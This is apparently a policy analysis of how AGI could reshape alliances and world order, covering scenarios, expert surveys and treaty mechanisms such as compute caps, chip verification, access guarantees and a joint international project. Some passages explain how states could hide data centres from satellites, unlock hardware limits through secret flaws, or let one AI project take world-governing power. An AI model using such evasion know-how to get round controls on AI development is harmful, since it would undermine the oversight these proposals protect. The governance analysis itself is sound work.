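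Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) extends the idea of a runaway leader, arguing that the first AGI project could become a world government without anyone planning it. In the paper's scenario, developers can make an AGI follow instructions reliably, so someone has to decide whose instructions it follows, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If the AGI then improves itself so quickly that it becomes superintelligent before other countries can react, the board would control a system that might be able to automate almost the whole economy, raise an army and disarm every rival without bloodshed. Whether to hand power back would then be up to the board.

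The likelihood that an AI project ends up governing the world depends on how fast and how long AI keeps improving itself, whether the project needs anything from outsiders during that time, and who runs it. A private company is least likely to reach that position, because its own government can watch it and take it over. Other countries could restrain a project run by one government by threatening war or withholding parts for chipmaking. A project run by several allied governments would be harder to restrain, because the whole chip supply chain could lie within its member countries.

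Forethought nevertheless prefers a project run by a coalition of democracies, because one member could resist another that became authoritarian. The arrangement would be temporary, and each country would have a fixed share of the votes based on its size. Under one vote per country, a state of 3.4 million people would have about 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. But if vote shares changed with population, a country could seize power by rapidly creating digital citizens.

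Forethought describes the note as work in progress and accepts that other considerations could outweigh these recommendations. The weakest step in the argument is probably the bloodless disarming of rivals, since Fearon gives detailed reasons to think that even AGI could not reliably defeat nuclear deterrence. Even if the argument is only partly right, it still matters for alliances, because a project could dictate terms to a small state such as Belgium without being able to disarm China.

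### One dominant state

These studies and the earlier evidence suggest five broad outcomes for a loosely allied order. In one, the leading state becomes dominant. Most compute stays on its territory, AI speeds up AI research there, and other states cannot copy the results. Its government restricts access for security reasons, then finds it useful for bargaining. Allies stay because they would lose the technology if they left. The order could look very stable, as the Warsaw Pact did for decades, while its members lost much of their independence.

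An early sign would be the lag between the best American models and everyone else's growing from a few months to more than a year. Another would be lasting licence requirements for foreign users. The most worrying sign for allies would probably be American factories being able to make leading chips without Taiwanese production or Dutch machines, because allies would then lose their strongest threat, which is to withhold those supplies.

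Copying could prevent this outcome, as could allied suppliers if they used their leverage together while they still had it. Dominance might also be less profitable than it looks. Forethought points out that most of the other inputs AI needs to create economic value are outside the United States, so countries with access to AI could keep much of the gain.

### Two closed blocs

If neither superpower can pull ahead in AI, each may try to close off its own group of states. Export controls by one side lead the other to make its own chips and models. The two sides then trade less, so each has less to lose from the next round of controls. In RAND's "Cold War 2" scenario, the United States and China build AGI of roughly equal capability and try to lock other countries into their systems.

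A division into two blocs could make alliances firmer. Snyder argued that allies have less reason to fear abandonment when there are only two great powers, because each has a strong interest in keeping its allies out of the other's control. The risk of war between the blocs would probably be higher, though, because trade would do less to restrain them.

If rival blocs formed, American suppliers might require customers to give up Chinese models, or the two sides might adopt safety standards that no single product could meet. The low price of Chinese models makes either division harder to sustain. Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes African developers' choice of model as a practical matter of affordability, access and agency. An alliance that wanted its members to avoid cheap Chinese models would have to lower the price of its own or persuade members to pay more.

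### Many producers in a looser order

AI could instead spread widely, because training becomes cheaper or because followers keep copying the leaders. An ally with several good suppliers has little to fear from losing one. The leading state would have less power to threaten its allies and less to offer them, so governments may choose different partners for defence, trade and AI. A Chatham House paper argues that trends such as the boom in defence technology could lead to a multipolar and probably fragmented AI industry that one or two countries would find harder to dominate.

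Open-weight models would lag less, and more countries would train competitive models of their own. Chips would also have to come from more places, because even ten model developers would not be very independent if they all relied on TSMC. Cost is the main obstacle. Reed's interview with the Carnegie fellow Anton Leicht gives an estimate of about $500 billion over four years for a group of allied democracies to build frontier models. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what five American companies were on course to spend in 2026.

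In RAND's Wild Frontier scenario, this order goes wrong because AGI becomes so cheap that criminals and political extremists have it too, and governments exhaust themselves dealing with the damage. States would also find it harder to agree on limits to dangerous development, because more of them would be able to break those limits. A serious accident could reverse the spread of AI by prompting governments to restrict who may build it.

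### A negotiated joint regime

A joint regime would need both powers to fear the technology more than falling behind, and to be able to check on each other. Katzke (2025) models the race to superintelligence as a "trust dilemma" and concludes that cooperation is achievable. In such a dilemma, as in the RAND race model with a harm of 30, each side will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. An accident could make both sides fear the technology enough, but they would still need inspectors or monitoring equipment to be confident that the other was holding back.

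In RAND's Corked Bottle scenario, a large accident leads the United States and China to sign a treaty that limits AGI and opens data centres to international monitoring. The treaty slows development but leaves their rivalry unchanged. Monitoring is patchy, both governments secretly continue developing AGI, and each watches for unexplained scientific breakthroughs or economic growth that might show the other is cheating.

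A published threshold for reporting incidents, a budget for inspectors or a first visit to a data centre would be a better sign that such a regime is coming than summit statements. If either side's lead were growing rapidly, a deal would be less likely, because that side would expect better terms later. Allies could be safer under a joint regime and still resent it, particularly if two governments wrote the rules and the rest learned about them afterwards.

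### Breakdown

The order could break down through war or because states abandon it. In RAND's Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears that the American lead in AI and the loss of advanced chips will leave it permanently weaker, so it takes radical action, perhaps against Taiwan. Such action makes sense only if Chinese leaders believe that controlling a few important places would stop American progress.

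They would also need to see the danger in time. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, China may be taken by surprise if AI improves too fast, and the United States may never gain a decisive advantage if AI improves too slowly. War is therefore most likely at speeds in between. IAPS adds that Chinese leaders might misjudge what American progress would lead to, even if their spies reported it accurately.

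Allies could leave the alliance even if no one attacked it. If several concluded that the United States would neither defend them nor supply them reliably, they would make other arrangements, and each departure would make the alliance less valuable to the rest. GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* reports that formerly staunch partners are already exploring options that reduce American leverage over their military decisions.

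Notice of withdrawal from a defence treaty would be an unmistakable sign that an ally was leaving, but it would come late. Before that, the ally might begin a nuclear weapons programme or stop joining military plans that depend on American software. Attacks on data centres or chip factories would be a warning of war. Nuclear deterrence makes war less likely, and the cost of replacing American protection discourages allies from leaving. Slower AI progress would reduce both risks by giving governments time to adjust.

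### Where the events of 2026 fit

| Possible order | Events that fit | Events that do not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One dominant state | The American share of compute; the June controls on foreign access | The controls ended after 18 days; open-weight models trail by only months |
| Two closed blocs | Tighter American chip controls; China's draft export controls | The US-China incident channel; Chinese models that anyone can download |
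| Many producers | Strong open-weight models; European agencies that replaced Palantir | TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip |
| Joint regime | The incident channel; UN talks on autonomous weapons | No published thresholds or inspections |
| Breakdown | The dispute over Greenland; European doubts about American reliability | NATO still has 32 members; the EU joined Pax Silica |

The evidence is strongest for a mixture of dominance in hardware and wide availability of slightly older models. This mixture could last for years because some government jobs need newer models than others. A tax office can use last year's open-weight model, while an agency that has to find security flaws before attackers do may need the newest American one. An ally could therefore rely heavily on American models for cyber defence even if its civil service were fairly independent.

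The June controls point towards two possible orders. They showed how a dominant state might ration AI, but they also gave allies a reason to look for other suppliers. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes a narrow and probably shrinking American opportunity to shape how AI spreads. If that is right, controls that increase American influence this year could reduce it later.

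### How far can scenarios be trusted?

Pavel and colleagues chose RAND's eight scenarios for their possible impact and say they may be unlikely. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), by contrast, aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027*, a detailed story about an AI race. They wrote one ending in which the race continues and another in which development slows. When they published the story, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later, so the title was not a prediction that AGI would probably arrive by then.

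Events can rule out some scenarios. In the "Plateau" scenario from CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, AI models still make basic reasoning errors in 2026 and American investment stalls, but investment has grown instead. Ruling out one scenario doesn't make any particular alternative true, because a handful of scenarios covers only a small part of what could happen. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's GO-Science, builds five scenarios from six uncertainties, which would have 64 combinations even if each had only two possible values.

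Experts may also share blind spots. RAND interviewed mainly AI specialists, and Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios may neglect what those specialists overlooked. The interviewees also saw draft scenarios before giving their views, which probably influenced the possibilities they considered. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), which covers another set of RAND exercises, reports that participants' advice depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Those who expected a large advantage for whoever developed AGI first wanted a more aggressive response.

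Most of the studies treat alliances as fixed, which is their largest gap on this subject. RAND's scenarios measure gains and losses for the United States and its adversaries, and allies appear mainly as helpers, though Pavel and colleagues admit that a split among allies would undermine the coalition scenario. The Carnegie study takes the allies' perspective, but both of its main variables are technological, so a change in American policy or the loss of an ally does not by itself move a country from one world to another.

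Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses from foreign policy experts to a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank. Respondents moved sliders to show what they expected in 2035. On frontier AI, 54% leaned towards dozens of developers and 46% towards only two or three, with few choosing the middle. More than 80% expected the rules on AI to be closer to fragmented than to coherent.

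Those figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If every expert thought wide diffusion was slightly more likely than concentration, the figure could be 100% even though each expert put the chance at only a little over half. The slider also ran from two or three developers to dozens, so it is unclear where someone who expected eight should have put it.

The majority for diffusion depends on who answered, too. Only 32% of respondents aged 65 and over expected concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 61% of those aged 35 to 49. Weighting the three groups equally would put the total at about 49%. Of those who gave a location, 84% were in North America, so the survey contains little about what allied governments expect. The survey closed on 16 June, four days after the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models, so many respondents probably answered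 before the cutoff.

Respondents agreed more about what could change the outcome. More than 70% thought a serious accident would make AI governance more coherent, and the largest group saw a US-China agreement as the most likely route to a binding treaty among many states. But 43% thought such a treaty would concentrate AI in fewer hands. Brandt and Segal suggest that these respondents may have been thinking of nuclear arms control agreements, which limited how many states had the weapons.

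Other published probabilities concern when AI will reach a given level of ability. AI researchers in a survey cited by Pavel and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of machines automating all human tasks by 2047, and the AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. To turn these timelines into a probability of closed blocs or a joint regime, a forecaster would also have to estimate how governments would react, and none of these studies has published such an estimate.

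## Which arrangements between states could keep the order stable?

Governments can make some of these orders more likely through the agreements they choose. Researchers have proposed limits on AI development, guarantees of access among allies, shared models for middle powers and a single international AI project. Readers can judge each proposal by asking who must join, what members gain by staying, how others would notice cheating, and what would happen to a member that cheated. Membership is especially important because Barrett found that large treaties tend to achieve little.

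### Why AI is hard to limit by treaty

Arms control is easiest when inspectors can tell weapons from civilian goods and can examine the weapons without learning much else. Nuclear technology meets both conditions fairly well. For example, an inspector at a power reactor learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI is poorly suited to arms control. The same software can manage a company's supply chain or coordinate a swarm of attack drones, so inspectors would have to see the code, the training data and how the owner uses the system. Because AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, they would also learn commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the *dead zone* for arms control, and they think an AI version of the International Atomic Energy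 Agency would fail because of it.

An alternative proposal is for governments to make military AI look different from civilian AI. There is a precedent in rocketry. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles stood in hardened underground silos, where they could survive an attack, while space agencies still launched from above ground to lift heavier loads. Together these choices made missiles easy to tell from space rockets, though neither had much to do with arms control.

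Vaynman and Volpe propose an *AI cartel*, a small group of leading states and companies that would draw such a line on purpose. Military systems might carry a cryptographic watermark, run on special chips and isolated networks, and explain their decisions in a form people can check. Members would audit one another and refuse military AI to states that rejected the rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members export nuclear technology, put similar pressure on India, which could not buy sensitive technology from them until it won an exemption in 2008.

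Companies would join mainly for the money, because governments are large customers and could choose to buy only from members. American chemical companies accepted the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

The cartel has an obvious loophole, because a system without a military watermark isn't necessarily civilian. A state could hide a drone swarm by leaving off the watermark and calling the system crop-monitoring software. To catch this, auditors would have to examine civilian software too, which would put them back in the dead zone.

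Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel would work only if a member that cheated could not hide its advantage for long and would gain little from it. If AI progress is speeding up as much as METR's study suggests, governments cannot count on either condition. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that AI has no chokepoints through which one state could control it, which seems to conflict with TSMC's and ASML's dominance in chipmaking. Because so few companies can make advanced chips, governments might find it easier to limit hardware than software.

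### Checking chips and data centres

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them would cap the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model, with caps ranging from 10^24 to 10^27.

To enforce a cap, inspectors would have to track new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre, watch what the chips do there, and find any undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think the first two tasks are technically feasible. Few factories can make the chips, and in the worst case inspectors could have a data centre's power cut off if they were unsure what it was doing.

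States would find it hard to detect each other's hidden data centres. A site with 10,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. These estimates come from a single study, in which a program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. A state might be able to hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

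The damage a hidden site could do depends on the cap. The next table shows how long such a site would take to reach different caps, assuming each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second.

| Hidden chips | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

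With a cap of 10^27, inspectors could focus on very large sites. A cap of 10^24 would prevent more kinds of dangerous training, but a state could break it in a month with a site that satellites would probably miss. Governments would also have to keep lowering the cap, because better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less compute.

Many of the tools for watching the chips do not exist yet. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Site visits, electricity monitoring and cloud companies' billing records are ready now. Tamper-resistant counters on chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and built-in off-switches still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. That may be too slow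 if the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right.

Checks on a chip's location could be ready sooner. A server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends using such checks first to enforce export controls, which would also test them for use in later AI agreements. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record traffic between a data centre and the outside world in a way both sides could trust, but the design is only an outline so far.

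### Chips that could prove what they did

The most ambitious idea is *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a second processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. It could certify how much compute a training run used, or that a company ran a particular safety test, without revealing the model. Rival states could design the processor together. If they trusted each other too little for that, each bloc could supply its own, and the chip would lock whenever the two disagreed. Ansari lists this among the ideas that still lack a working prototype.

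States could use these chips only to report violations, leaving governments to decide how to respond. Alternatively, the chips could block forbidden training, under rules that nobody could change without the approval of several governments.

An agreement with checks but no limits built into the chips themselves could collapse quickly, because every member would still have huge numbers of unrestricted chips. If one member cheated, or a false alarm made it look that way, the others could leave the same day and use them to start a dangerous race. Built-in limits would slow such a collapse, because a state that wanted to leave would first have to disable the limits or make new chips.

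Yet Aarne and Petrie think an agreement with checks alone would probably be more stable than one with rules built into the chips, because the other members could respond as soon as they saw a violation. With built-in rules, a state that secretly found a flaw could unlock its own chips while its rivals' stayed locked.

They support this with a small model of two states. Staying in the agreement is worth 1 to each. Winning a race is worth W, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If q is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and v is the first cheat's chance of winning if it does not, a state stays in as long as

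W × (1 − q) × v < 1

With W = 1.5 and q = 10%, the agreement holds if v is below 74%. If fast detection keeps v at 60%, cheating is worth 0.81, so nobody cheats. If a secret flaw in the locks raises v to 90%, cheating is worth 1.22 and the agreement fails. Checks that are too slow would also make it fail, since cheating is worth 1.08 even when v is 80%.

The model probably understates the appeal of cheating, because it treats defeat as no better than catastrophe. If losing the race were worth 0.5, v would have to be below 61%. A state that is already far ahead might not join. The other side could then offer it concessions, such as a larger share of the permitted compute.

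Neither paper settles how states should punish a violation. A threat to end the agreement over every breach would be hard to believe, and deterrence by sabotage would risk war. Withholding new chips is more promising because it does little harm to the other members, though a state that cheated could keep using the chips it already had. If a state said some of its chips had gone missing, the others could insist on revoking the digital licence those chips need to run. A state that broke a minor rule could regain trust by accepting more intrusive inspections.

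Any such limit would need the United States, China and the main chip-making countries to take part. Other states could supply neutral inspectors, a role that Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) suggests for middle powers. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails but needs the support of both superpowers.

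### Guaranteed access among allies

Allies could agree on access to models without waiting for China. The United States might promise to let allied governments and hospitals keep using American frontier models, and to give notice before any cut-off. In return, allies would protect the models from theft, enforce the same export rules, and supply chip-making equipment, energy or data.

Britain already has a small version of this. According to CEPA, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to let Britain's AI Security Institute test their models before release. The companies get expert testing, and British officials learn early what the models can do. But these agreements are with companies, so they would not stop the US government from ordering another cut-off. They also cover testing rather than everyday use.

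Even a short notice period could help. In the earlier example, a 10% yearly chance of a cut-off causing 150 in damage made an American model a bad choice for a ministry. If three months' notice let the ministry prepare and reduced the damage to 50, the model would become the better choice by 5 a year, even without a permanent backup.

Governments cut off access when they think there is an emergency, and a three-month notice period would leave plenty of time to misuse a dangerous model. An agreement could allow the United States to suspend public access at once but require notice before it cut off a list of approved allied users. The agreement could waive that notice if an ally had itself let the model leak.

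Everyone would know within hours if the United States broke the promise. Punishment would take longer to have an effect, because American data centres could run for months without new Dutch or Taiwanese supplies. In the Kreps collection, Mueller suggests that rewards work best when the benefits are continuous and depend on good behaviour. Yearly deliveries of equipment fit this well, but a tax break for an American data centre does not, because the ally can't take it back after a cut-off.

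Britain's experience with nuclear weapons shows how a promise of access can fail. In 1943 Britain and the United States secretly agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members didn't know about the agreement, banned sharing nuclear secrets, and Britain lost its access. The United States restored it in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. An access guarantee for AI would be safer if Congress approved it, and allies with some capability of their own would probably get better terms.

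Some British analysts would rely more on mutual dependence than on written promises. *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* recommends making Britain's continued access to AI serve the interests of both Washington and the AI companies, while ensuring Britain could cope without it. According to the University of Oxford (2026), a House of Commons committee has similarly warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies for access to technologies".

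The economist Cristina Caffarra argues in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) that this kind of bargaining would backfire, because tying European industry to American AI companies would deepen those companies' hold over it. The objection is strongest where Europe would pay with subsidies and its factories would come to depend on one supplier. It is weaker for a country that keeps a backup and controls something the United States needs every year, because a cut-off would then hurt both sides.

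### Could middle powers pool their resources?

Middle powers could also try to depend less on the United States by working together. Brookings argues that none of them can match American or Chinese AI alone but that together they can keep a meaningful choice between the two. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that more middle powers now see the need to cooperate, and it urges Britain to help.

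The most ambitious form of cooperation would be to build a frontier model together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside the United States and China. But some of them already work for American companies and might not want to leave. The blueprint also recommends pooling specialised data, but says that keeping up with the best models would probably take much more investment.

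The money promised so far is mostly national and small. The British sums in the table come from Particle.news' *UK Pitches Sovereign AI With Middle‑Power Allies Ahead of June Hardware Plan*.

| Commitment | Sum | Source of the money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sovereign AI Unit, to invest in AI companies | £500 million | British government |
| Research on new AI hardware | £100 million | British government |
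| Chips for public data centres | £100 million | British government |
| Up to seven large AI computing centres | About €30 billion | EU and national governments (at most €10 billion), companies |
| Research on what middle powers can do | About $10 million | Private foundations |

Leicht estimated that a group of democracies would need to spend $125 billion a year for four years to build frontier models. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia have a combined GDP of roughly $35 trillion, so this would take about 0.35% of their GDP each year. They could afford that, since the NATO members among them have promised to spend 5% of GDP on defence. But Britain's share would be about $14 billion a year, around twenty times the total funding of its Sovereign AI Unit. No government has offered anything close to that.

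Members would also have to decide who may use a joint model. If they released it openly, anyone could check it and run it, including countries that had paid nothing. If they kept it closed, they could shut out countries that stopped paying, but the country that hosted the data centres would have power over the others. Spreading the data centres across several members would reduce this risk at some extra cost.

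Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, shows that pooling resources can work but can take a long time. European governments wanted an alternative to the American GPS, whose signal the US military could restrict. Planning began in the 1990s, a private funding scheme collapsed in 2007, and the first services started in 2016. Britain had helped pay for the system but lost its role in developing the secure government signal when it left the EU. A frontier AI model developed on that timetable would be out of date long before it was finished.

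RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* advises countries like Britain and Canada to focus on using AI widely, since models a little behind the best are good enough for most purposes. That seems right for factories and hospitals, but it wouldn't be enough for cyber defence, where the newest models matter most.

Shared compute would be a cheaper compromise. Members could buy data centres together and run open-weight models on them, which would protect public services from a cut-off without requiring a frontier model. They would still need foreign chips, and each member would have to accept rules about who gets priority when compute runs short, as it might in a crisis.

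Common bargaining costs even less, but members would be tempted to make separate deals. Suppose five countries would each gain 6 by holding out together, and Washington offers 8 to the first one that settles. Each then has a reason to settle first, as Argentina did in the grain embargo. The EU is better placed than most groups because its members already negotiate trade agreements together. But the Dutch government decides whether ASML may export a particular machine, so the EU cannot bargain with its best asset unless the Netherlands agrees.

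### One international project

Some researchers want to replace the race with a single project, in which several governments would jointly build and control the most advanced AI. In the strongest version, members would also give up their own frontier projects. Members would have less to fear from each other's progress, and each would share in the results.

A joint AI project would have to include the United States, or it would become another competitor. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, so it would give up more control than any other member. It might agree to join after a frightening accident, or if its chip suppliers made future deliveries conditional on joining. A project that also included China would do the most to end the race, but would require the most trust.

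A project limited to allies could worsen relations with China. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argue that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. If a coalition pulled ahead quickly, that would be the kind of sudden shift in power that is dangerous in Powell's model. Promising China a share of the benefits might help if China believed the promise.

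Members could cheat by running their own secret projects, perhaps with ideas taken from the joint one. The others would have to search for hidden data centres, just as they would under a cap on compute. Expulsion would be a weak punishment for a member that had already copied the model.

Concentrated power is the most serious objection, as Forethought's scenario of an AI project that becomes a world government shows. Rival projects can at least restrain one another. One safeguard would be chips that start a large training run only after several governments have approved it cryptographically. Ansari classes this idea as speculative, with no prototype and no settled answer to what happens if one government fails to respond. The chips would also do little to control how the members used a model they had already trained.

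Strong safeguards slow decisions down. If ten governments must all approve a training run and each has a 95% chance of doing so in time, there is only a 60% chance that all ten will. If seven approvals are enough, the run almost always goes ahead, but three governments could end up paying for a system they opposed. ITER, a fusion reactor that China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building together in France, shows how slow joint projects can be. Its members signed the agreement in 2006, expected to start the machine in 2016, and now plan to begin research in 2034.

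*Security* also gets harder as members join. If each of ten members had a 2% yearly chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% a year. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who joined the American atomic bomb project with the British team, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. The members could keep the model at a few guarded sites, but those without a site might doubt that they had real control. Including China would remove one reason for theft, though it would give Chinese officials secrets that American companies now try to protect.

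### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Who must join | Gain from staying | How others notice cheating | What happens to a cheat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI cartel | Leading AI states and companies | A clearer view of rivals' weapons; government contracts | Audits and watermarks | Loses contracts and military AI |
| Compute cap with checks only | US, China, chip-making states | Less risk of catastrophe | Inspections, satellites, chip tracking | Others withhold chips or leave |
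| Compute cap built into chips | US, China, chip-making states | Less risk of catastrophe or sudden collapse | Signs of tampering | Its chips lock, unless it has found a flaw |
| Guaranteed access | US and allies it needs | Models for allies; supplies and security for the US | Users lose access; models leak | Loses supplies or access |
| Middle-power pool | Several rich middle powers | Protection from a cut-off | Missed payments; separate deals | Loses the shared models or compute |
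| Joint AI project | US and chip-making states, ideally China | A share of control and benefits | Searches for secret projects | Expulsion, which may come too late |

Access guarantees and shared compute are the easiest arrangements to start, since they require neither China's participation nor new chips. They would make alliances more secure but do little to slow a race between the superpowers. A compute cap could slow the race, but neither superpower has agreed to one.

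In a report on why governments have failed to agree on AI rules, Chatham House (2026) calls coordination "close to impossible" under present conditions because the leading states put national advantage first. It recommends preparing now for a crisis that might change their minds. Similar preparation helped governments adopt the convention on notification of nuclear accidents soon after Chernobyl. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the subject the year before.
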